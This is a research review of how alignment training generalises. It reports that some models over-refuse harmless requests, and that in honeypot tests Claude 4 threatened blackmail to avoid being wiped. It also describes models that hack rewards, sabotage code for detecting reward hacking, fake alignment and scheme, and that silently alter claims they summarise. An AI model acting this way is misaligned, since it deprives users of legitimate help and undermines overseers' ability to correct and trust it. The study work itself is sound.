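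Xie and colleagues also trained the model on just ten examples from each dataset. This raised average safety to between 88 and 98%, which suggests that the model had already learned a good deal about harm and needed only a little more training to act on it. But the ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful, and the model trained on them refused 56% of the harmless questions. A model seems to need harmless examples as well to learn when not to refuse.

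R1-ACT caused the least over-refusal, but in its original wording it reduced MATH500 accuracy to 20%. Because a method that causes little over-refusal can still have a high safety tax, a developer has to measure both.

### Changing a source without telling the reader

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that users may not notice, whereas they can see a refusal. When models were asked to summarise a document with a false or harmful claim, they often changed the claim without mentioning it. The habit of not spreading misinformation makes sense when a model answers in its own voice, but it had carried over to a task that required the model to report what someone else wrote.

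The test contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are identical except that one makes a claim that models tend to agree with and the other makes the opposite claim. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, even if the model adds a separate note of disagreement. The faithfulness gap is the rate of faithful summaries for documents whose claims models tend to agree with, minus the rate for documents that make the opposite claims.

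Every aligned model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was often larger in bigger models. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it tended to fail openly. On documents about safety and social topics, it refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing versions and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%.

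Preference tuning had the largest effect of any training stage. In Tulu 3 70B, an openly documented model, the gap was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 points after preference tuning. On the safety and social documents, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that reversed the claim without any indication rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

To test whether safety data was responsible, Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it. Removing the safety data reduced the gap after preference tuning by 7.5 points on the safety documents, but by only 1.6 points overall, from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety examples contribute to the problem, but most of the gap has other causes. The model also relies on its own knowledge when a document contradicts that knowledge, and it did so slightly more without the safety data.

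Changing the preference data was a more successful remedy. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the usual preference pairs treat a faithful summary of an objectionable document as the worse answer. They rebuilt the pairs to make it the better one and repeated only the preference tuning, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Telling models in the prompt to be faithful was less reliable and made five of fifteen models worse. For one of these, Gemma 3 12B, the instruction also ruled out the separate notes of disagreement that had kept many of its summaries faithful.

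The documents resembled official reports of large studies, which affects how models fail. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37 to 46% of their summaries when asked directly. But they mostly weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims", and almost never reversed it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this form of negative transfer emergent misalignment.

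*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code when the requests presented it as educational. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer, because someone who hides a flaw from a user is behaving quite differently from a teacher who demonstrates one.

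Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on bad advice can make it broadly misaligned, just as training on bad code can. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any area produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

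The explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect is an erosion of safety training, can't be complete. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### Persona features

To see what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Their method had four steps:

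1. Measure how much each of 2.1 million features rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and keep the 1,000 that rose most.
2. Add each of these to the activations of the original GPT-4o and see whether it starts to misbehave.
3. Subtract the effective ones from the misaligned models and see whether they improve.
4. Read the texts that activate these features most strongly.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. How much this feature rose also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Several of the others represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

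After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as playing a role, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to their original rates. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so this weakening may account for part of the misalignment.

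More than one feature is behind this harmful behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas a sarcasm feature made it less accurate. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

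Wang and colleagues think a model trained on insecure code learns something broader than writing insecure code because pretraining has already taught it many personas, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also affects how the model answers everything else. This would explain why the model might recommend bank robbery, even though the dataset contains no such advice and the model could fit the data perfectly by learning only to write insecure code.

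A made-up example shows how much more training can strengthen a general persona than a narrow rule. Let the model's tendency to write insecure code be $z = 5p + q$, where $p$ is the strength of a malicious persona and $q$ is the strength of a new rule that applies only to Python. Both start at zero. Because $z$ is five times as sensitive to $p$ as to $q$, a step of gradient descent changes $p$ five times as much. The persona then contributes 25 times as much to $z$ as the rule does, or about 96% of the change. The training data also contains no ordinary questions, so training never penalises the persona for appearing outside coding tasks.

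The reinforcement learning results support this account. Imitation gives the model thousands of complete examples, which might contain traces of the misaligned instructions used to produce them. Reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each answer, yet rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

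If misalignment spreads through a few strong features, it should also be easy to reverse, and in one set of tests it was. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave a bad answer only 0.1% of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Although the health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour, the model retrained on it still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

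### When reward hacking spreads

These experiments used deliberately bad data, but a model can also learn bad behaviour in ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, through documents or its prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and sabotage work. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to undermine the code in 12% of cases.

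The team then gave the model ordinary chat-based safety training. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. This makes the quick repair in Wang and colleagues' experiments less reassuring, because their main test consists of questions asked in chat. A small amount of good data might remove the misbehaviour in chat but not when the model uses tools.

Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. This resembles Betley and colleagues' result with educational code, because in both cases the instructions gave an innocent reason for the behaviour.

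The evidence from other training set-ups is weaker. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their code and models. According to a reader's comment on their post, misalignment was low on every test but one, with fairly wide error bars. On average, it was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, which appears to contradict Anthropic's finding. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that hacked its rewards on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

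### Shared features can spread good or bad behaviour

Suppose a trait of strength $p$ contributes $a_j p$ to a model's behaviour on task $j$, where $a_j$ is a fixed weight. Training that changes the trait's strength by $\delta$ then changes the behaviour by $a_j\delta$. The weights are the same whether $\delta$ is positive or negative, so if honesty learned in one subject readily spreads to others, dishonesty can too.

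None of the conditions for good transfer prevents this harm. A diverse set of tasks, for example, can still reward bad uses of the shared features. A developer who relies on broad transfer has to be more careful about errors in the data, especially near the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained on a mix of correct and subtly wrong health advice and saw some misalignment once a quarter of the answers were wrong.

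The persona features may give an earlier warning than tests of behaviour. In the same mixtures, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. Developers can use this warning only if they know which features to watch, and Wang and colleagues found these by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.

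Jagadeesh and colleagues cite emergent misalignment as a reason to think that good traits might spread in the same way. When they fine-tuned their trait-trained model and a baseline on inaccurate and unsafe medical answers, the trait-trained model kept more of its good behaviour.

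## Reinforcement learning on good traits across many domains

If training on bad car maintenance advice can make a model recommend crimes, training on honest medical advice might make it more honest about other things. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning at OpenAI. To their surprise, rewarding good behaviour only in health conversations also improved behaviour in other domains, and they say this finding partly inspired the larger study.

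### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Rewarding a general trait makes sense only if different kinds of good behaviour have something in common. To test this, the team compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of topics such as deception, sycophancy and health advice. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, compared with the −0.019 to 0.029 expected by chance. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8% when the scores were shuffled. Good behaviour on one evaluation therefore tends to go with good behaviour on others, but the common factor leaves most of the variation unexplained. Adjusting for the models' scores in science, mathematics and programming lowered the average correlation to 0.063, which suggests that some of the overlap reflects general ability.

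The team then chose fifteen traits to reward, including truthfulness, stating assumptions and uncertainty, staying open to correction, planning for what could go wrong, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A few, such as fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer, have more to do with usefulness than safety. The twelve domains include health, law, engineering, creative writing, games and national security.

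A language model wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received descriptions of a trait and a domain and had to invent a realistic situation in which neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough. Each conversation has its own rubric listing what a good answer should do and avoid.

In one engineering example, a warehouse tour starts in 50 minutes and the director wants the robots' status lights to look brighter. That requires a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are busy. The rubric rewards a plan that doesn't update the whole fleet just for appearance, sets conditions for stopping and undoing the update, and states the remaining risk plainly.

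These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mix. The baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual mix alone.

### Results on 53 other evaluations

On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 60.7 out of 100 and the baseline scored 40.6. A more informative comparison used 53 evaluations built independently of the training data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant.

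The remaining nine evaluations did not improve, and three of them declined significantly. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the nine, so a developer can't tell from the paper what the training might make worse. The error bars reflect variation between test questions but not between training runs, so a second run might have improved a somewhat different set of evaluations.

Some of the gains transferred to tool use, although the training did not explicitly reward good behaviour with tools. In a test of deceptive tool use, the trait-trained model still misbehaved in 67.8% of cases, compared with 91.3% for the baseline.

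To test whether the new training data alone explained the improvement, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The variety of situations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, which came from rewarding the traits.

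A model could also score better just by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat it refused 2.7%, compared with 1.5%. To separate refusals from better answers, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on requests that neither model refused. The table shows six of the 20 evaluations in this comparison. Higher scores are better.

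| Evaluation | Refused by baseline (%) | Refused by trait-trained model (%) | Baseline score without refusals | Trait-trained score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that tempt the model to cheat | 3.4 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 36.4 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 7.0 | 40.0 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| Medical questions | 0.7 | 8.5 | 33.8 | 41.7 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5 | 30.6 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
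| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Scheming | 27.3 | 37.4 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The trait-trained model did better on 19 of the 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. Seven of the 20 test the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on those was 20 points, compared with about 6 on the other 13. In the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, the gain nearly disappears, so refusing more often may account for much of the overall improvement on those two. Refusing can be the right response to a request to deceive someone, but it is a narrower change than becoming more honest.

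The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The artificial tests may have left more room for improvement, but we would also expect this difference if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

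The training did not measurably reduce the model's capabilities. The trait-trained model scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a programming benchmark and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. The programming gain is surprising because the model had 5% less ordinary training data, and the paper does not explain it. If the model became more capable in general, that could explain some of its gains on tests that depend on factual accuracy.

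### Leaving out health, and training on nothing else

Training without the health and science conversations improved results on tests of health and mental health about as much as training on all twelve domains. Some of these tests use rubrics written by physicians. The baseline was also trained on OpenAI's other health data, so that data can't explain the gains.

The reverse experiment, in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, gave more striking results. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, it scored 40.0, compared with 13.6 for the baseline. It also scored better on avoiding deception in its written reasoning (66.3 compared with 59.5) and on general questions about alignment (98.3 compared with 94.0). On a test for emergent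 misalignment, the difference of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance.

Training on a single domain therefore produced broad transfer. This can be consistent with the theory's emphasis on task diversity, because diversity in the theory depends on which features the tasks use, and two tasks on the same subject can use quite different ones. One health conversation might require the model to withdraw a citation it can't verify, while another might require it to identify a danger the user has not asked about. In one evaluation example, a user about to stop taking a benzodiazepine says no doctor is needed and asks only for calming films. The baseline model recommended some films and suggested checking in with someone if the user felt rough. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to get medical advice, and then suggested films.

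In terms of the three-feature example, conversations about honesty, hidden danger and openness to correction point in different directions even if they are all about medicine. Adding conversations about law or engineering changes the inputs but may not add a new direction. That would explain why training on health conversations alone was enough, provided they covered many of the traits.

The experiment can't show how much the other eleven domains add, because the health-only and twelve-domain models were tested on different sets of evaluations. On the coding tasks, the health-only model scored 40.0, and the twelve-domain model scored 36.4 on the tasks that neither it nor the baseline refused. There is no sign here that the extra domains helped on that test, but the scores come from slightly different sets of answers and from one training run each.

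The team also trained on all fifteen traits, leaving none out, and tested seven of them individually. A researcher could keep the number of conversations fixed, vary the number of domains and the number of traits separately, and test every model on a trait missing from its training. If diversity of features is what matters, removing traits should hurt performance on the missing trait more than removing domains does.

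Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may be closer to the training than they look. For example, admitting a medical error and declining to fake a program's test results could both depend on one tendency towards honesty. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis that alignment may depend on relatively few underlying traits, so training those traits improves many behaviours at once. The weak correlations between evaluations suggest that the number of traits is still well above one.

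Even if the hypothesis is right, we still need to explain why rewarding a trait in one setting makes it more common in others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Measuring these pressures in this kind of training might show whether the trait conversations, which make up 5% of training, strengthen honesty directly or counteract a pressure towards cheating in the other 95%.

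### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Good behaviour that transfers widely might still be easy to override. The team tested this by starting each conversation with instructions to adopt a persona. One persona gave misleading medical guidance, another gave harmful answers about mental health, and a third gave careful medical guidance. The table shows average scores across five health and mental health evaluations.

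| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Misleading medical guidance | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Harmful mental health answers | 18.4 | 42.3 |
| Careful medical guidance | 48.3 | 54.8 |

The harmful personas lowered the trait-trained model's score much less than the baseline's, while the careful persona raised both models' scores by about nine points. This suggests that the trait-trained model had not become unresponsive to instructions in general. But all five evaluations concern health, which was among its training domains, so the experiment doesn't show that the resistance would transfer to a domain outside its training.

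In the fine-tuning experiment, the team trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On two health benchmarks, the trait-trained model lost 31 and 21 points, and the comparison model lost 35 and 30. Outside health, the training affected the trait-trained model much less than the comparison model. On the test for emergent misalignment, the trait-trained model lost 8 points and the comparison model lost 36. On the general alignment questions, they lost 7 and 46.

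Some of the benefit may come from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the comparison model received none. Resistance to later training can also be a drawback. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that harmful personas might become entrenched in the same way. A developer who discovers a mistake in the rewards also needs a model that further training can still correct.

### A replication with open models

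OpenAI did not publish the training data, so other researchers built their own. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the core experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. For the ordinary part of the training, they used public tasks with checkable answers, including medical exam questions. At each of the 100 steps in a run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the algorithm reinforced the better answers to each prompt. Each run used about 51,000 answers in total and changed only a small adapter.

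Training on the traits improved the model's results on alignment benchmarks and its trait scores in domains left out of training. It also made the model harder to steer with harmful personas. The data, the ordinary training tasks and the size of the experiment all differed from OpenAI's, so the effect does not depend on something peculiar to the company's private data.

The results were much weaker on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not be good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models may already behave well enough to leave little room for improvement.

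If the data is too poor, better conversations should restore the effect, but if the models have little left to learn, the method may work mainly on models that have had less safety training. Testing the released checkpoints is one way to distinguish these two explanations. If the models have little left to learn, gains should be small where a model already scores high and larger where it scores low, whereas poor data would produce small gains in both cases. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that even strong models have some room to improve, since its recent ones were still relatively weak on openness to correction and making uncertainty visible.

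### Automated researchers that fix one failure at a time

A developer could also look for a separate remedy for each kind of misbehaviour, instead of training many traits at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and built on one another's results.

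The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for the same failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is a share of one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.8 and 0 give an overall score of 0, while shares of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.4. The smallest eigenvalue plays a similar role in the theory of shared features, where using some directions heavily can't make up for neglecting another.

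Each failure also had one benchmark that the agents never saw. It used new scenarios for some failures and a new dataset or format for others. For prompt injection, for example, the agents improved the model on text tasks, and the unseen benchmark tested the model as an agent with tools. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method did better than the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the automated audits, in which another model invents new scenarios over several turns.

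Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a team of agents works on only one benchmark. One team's best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on its prompt injection benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two benchmarks the team had not worked on. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Every team improved results on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within three percentage points of zero.

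Some methods raised the score on a single jailbreak benchmark by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A check for over-refusal ruled out these methods, but they show how a narrow target can reward bad behaviour it doesn't measure.

This is some of the most direct evidence that diversity matters for safety training, although the tests used to choose a method varied and the training data may not have. A single domain can evidently be enough, as in the health-only result, where the model learned from a rubric for truthfulness that describes a general virtue and applies it to many difficult situations. A single benchmark usually isn't enough, because a search for the highest score can succeed by exploiting the benchmark's format.

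All ten selected remedies lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so all ten passed the check on general ability. The main experiments used a separately trained model for each failure, so they don't show whether a remedy for deception also reduces sycophancy or makes it worse.

In another experiment, the team addressed all ten failures together, partly because fixing one can make another worse. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The search directly targeted this audit, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

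### The argument for broader training sets

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends that developers add a small share of unusual, high-stakes decisions to safety training instead of hoping that good conduct in small tasks will extend to them. For example, a user might argue that a model should copy itself outside its developer's control to prevent a disaster, or the model might realise that it could influence people to run the world in a way most of them would prefer.

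The essay distinguishes varying features that matter from varying details that should make no difference, and illustrates both with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases. A fork with two or six lies outside them, so the training set should include such cases, and someone has to decide how to classify them. Varying colour, lighting and surface pattern, which don't matter, teaches the network to ignore them. For safety training, the corresponding steps would be to add new kinds of decisions and to vary the length, setting and details of each scenario.

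In OpenAI's study, the fifteen traits vary the decision and the twelve domains mostly vary the setting. The health-only experiment removed most of the variation in subject but still produced broad improvement, which suggests that varied decisions matter more than varied settings. The control that rewarded only helpfulness also suggests that varied situations do little unless the rewards favour the right behaviour in them. The 5% share supports the hope expressed in the essay that a small proportion of broader examples can be enough.

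The same results weaken the case for training on every high-stakes decision directly. Rewarding honesty in medical conversations reduced cheating on code, even though those conversations did not involve code. But cheating on a coding task is much closer to ordinary work than deciding whether to escape human control, so this is limited evidence about the decisions that matter most in the essay.

Training on those decisions could also backfire. If developers teach a model to say it only wants to be a helpful assistant, while most of its training rewards something else, a model that reasons well might conclude that it has been misled about its goals. The essay treats this as an open question, since nobody knows how to define such a system's "true goal".

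A reader of *Broadening the training set for alignment* raised a more immediate problem, claiming that Anthropic had already tried such training with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model became more aware of being evaluated. The reader considered keeping a reliable set of unseen tests the hardest part of the approach. The author conceded the point and called it bad news for alignment, because the alternative is to avoid training on the most important decisions and hope that good behaviour on less important ones carries over.

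In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across more than 180 test environments unlike those in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of this apparent transfer may have come from the model recognising the tests. Its written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that believing this made covert actions less likely.

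The health-only experiment suggests that a developer could keep the tests useful by rewarding good traits in ordinary subjects and leaving all scenarios about escape or sabotage out of training. Good results would then be more convincing, because the model would have had no chance to learn what those tests look like, but it would also never have practised the decisions that matter most.

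## Training on reasons, principles and varied settings

If a developer keeps every scenario about sabotage or blackmail out of training, any good behaviour in such scenarios has to transfer from other training. Anthropic has trained models both on scenarios much like its tests and on material that looks nothing like them, and Kutasov and colleagues compare the results. They conclude that good behaviour transfers further when the training also teaches a model why the behaviour is right.

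### What Claude 4's training left out

The tests, which researchers call honeypot evaluations, give an AI agent a strong goal and tempt it with an unethical way to protect that goal. In one, the agent reads a company's email, learns that a manager is about to wipe the agent, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to expose him. Another test gives the agent a chance to sabotage research, and a third gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime.

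Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for skills such as coding might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered agentic settings, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation, and think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as we would expect if safety training had tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude.

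They also argue that training after pretraining can't have caused the problem, because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning even in a model trained without the new safety data. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about how training on coding and other skills affects misbehaviour.

### Ten thousand examples close to the test

The team tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by misbehaving, for example by sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not do so, about 30 million tokens in total, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Average misbehaviour on the three honeypot evaluations fell only from 22% to 15%.

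They then changed how the responses were written by adding an instruction to the system prompt during generation and removing it before training. The best instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, act openly and within society's rules, and object to an unjust rule but leave the final decision to humans. Training on responses generated with it reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

The AI refuses in both sets of examples, but it gives different amounts of thought to the ethics. In one response written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to boats spends most of its answer on the weaknesses of a rival system and then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In one written with the instruction, an AI that could alter performance data explains that this would be falsification. It calls the measure it is judged by unfair and plans to object through the proper channels. (The explanations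 are part of the visible response. The team had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.)

Kutasov and colleagues infer that a model learns more from admirable reasoning than from correct actions alone. But the instruction that changed the reasoning also made the AI more open about the conflict and more willing to defer to people, and either habit could lower misbehaviour in these tests by itself. A researcher could isolate the effect of the reasons by deleting the explanations from the better responses, keeping the actions, and training another copy of the model on the result.

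### Advice to people in dilemmas

The team's most efficient dataset put a person in the dilemma instead of the AI. In each conversation, a user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and asks Claude what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval, because attackers move faster than staff can approve a response. Claude declines to choose the threshold for requiring approval and says the decision belongs with the operations team, leadership and perhaps regulators. It suggests ways to speed up approval, such as agreeing in advance on responses to known attacks.

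Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The team needed about 85 million tokens of the improved honeypot examples, 28 times as many, to match that. The model trained on advice also did better overall on a broader automated assessment than models trained on either 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. None of the advice conversations required the model to act for itself or use a tool, so the improvement transferred from chat to agentic tasks.

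To make the data, Claude picked principles from its constitution, invented a scenario for each, and drafted and revised the user's message. It then answered the message with instructions to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, rewrote the answer. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%, close to the original model's 22%.

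The advice data hardly worked with unrevised answers, so most of its benefit came from the quality of the answers, not just from being unlike the test. The honeypot examples never went through that final rewriting, so the 28-fold difference is hard to attribute to the kind of situation alone.

The data also resembled the test more in content than in form. The process began with a description of the failure the team wanted to fix, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and Claude chose principles relevant to it. The team compared many datasets on the same three evaluations, so the best dataset's lead may be partly luck. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence of transfer.

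This result is consistent with the theory that safe execution is harder to transfer than competence, because the safe action in all three honeypots is much the same, which is to leave the unethical option alone. An adviser that has learned to weigh a goal against people's right to oversee it has already learned most of what the agent needs. The same data might help much less with an agent that has to learn when each of a company's approval rules applies.

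### Documents and stories about Claude's character

If the advice worked by teaching principles, teaching the constitution itself might work too. The team generated documents about the constitution in the style of pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, including some that criticised it. They trained a base model on these documents and then on a small set of general chats so that it could hold a conversation. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents and some stories reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. A large mixture with more emphasis on fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced it from 65% to 19%.

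None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They included the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

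Documents taught the content of the constitution better than chat conversations with the same information. The team thinks this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, whereas chat examples might teach them to make up confident answers about themselves. However, the models did not fully apply the knowledge to themselves. Like Claude Opus 4.5, they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

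The gains also survived further training. The team prepared four versions of a small model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and gave each the same reinforcement learning. Those three kept their advantage and improved further. The reinforcement learning was again for harmlessness, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would survive a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

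### Tools that the model never needs

Most of Anthropic's chat training for harmlessness consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. The team gave some of these tasks tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, but kept the user's message the same. Some of the new system prompts described a situation in which helping would supposedly be acceptable. The tools did not help with the request, and a human user was always present.

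Scores on the honeypot evaluations improved faster during reinforcement learning when these tasks were included. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect small but significant where they present the data, and substantial in their introduction. Because tools and system prompts changed together, we can't tell which helped. A plausible explanation is that a model trained only on plain chat learns to be careful only there, and that training with irrelevant tools teaches it that their presence doesn't affect whether it should help.

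The benefits of advice, documents and varied tasks were cumulative, and Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the techniques would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Most of the experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models, and the results may depend on details specific to Anthropic's training.

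### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues studied how documents and demonstrations work together. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Their procedure, model spec midtraining, has two steps after pretraining:

1. Train the base model on a varied collection of generated documents that discuss the spec, covering both what it asks for and why.
2. Fine-tune the model on conversations that show behaviour in line with the spec.

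The first step helps because demonstrations alone leave open what a model should learn. In the cheese experiment, a preference for cream cheese over Brie could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones, and the earlier documents determined which a model learned. Copies trained on the documents but then fine-tuned on general instructions instead of the cheese data showed the values less strongly in new areas, so the demonstrations helped make the model act on the interpretation the documents supplied.

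Several rules can fit the training tasks equally well but disagree on new ones. One way to choose between them is to add tasks on which they disagree. Li and colleagues instead changed which rule the model was inclined to learn, without adding any demonstrations.

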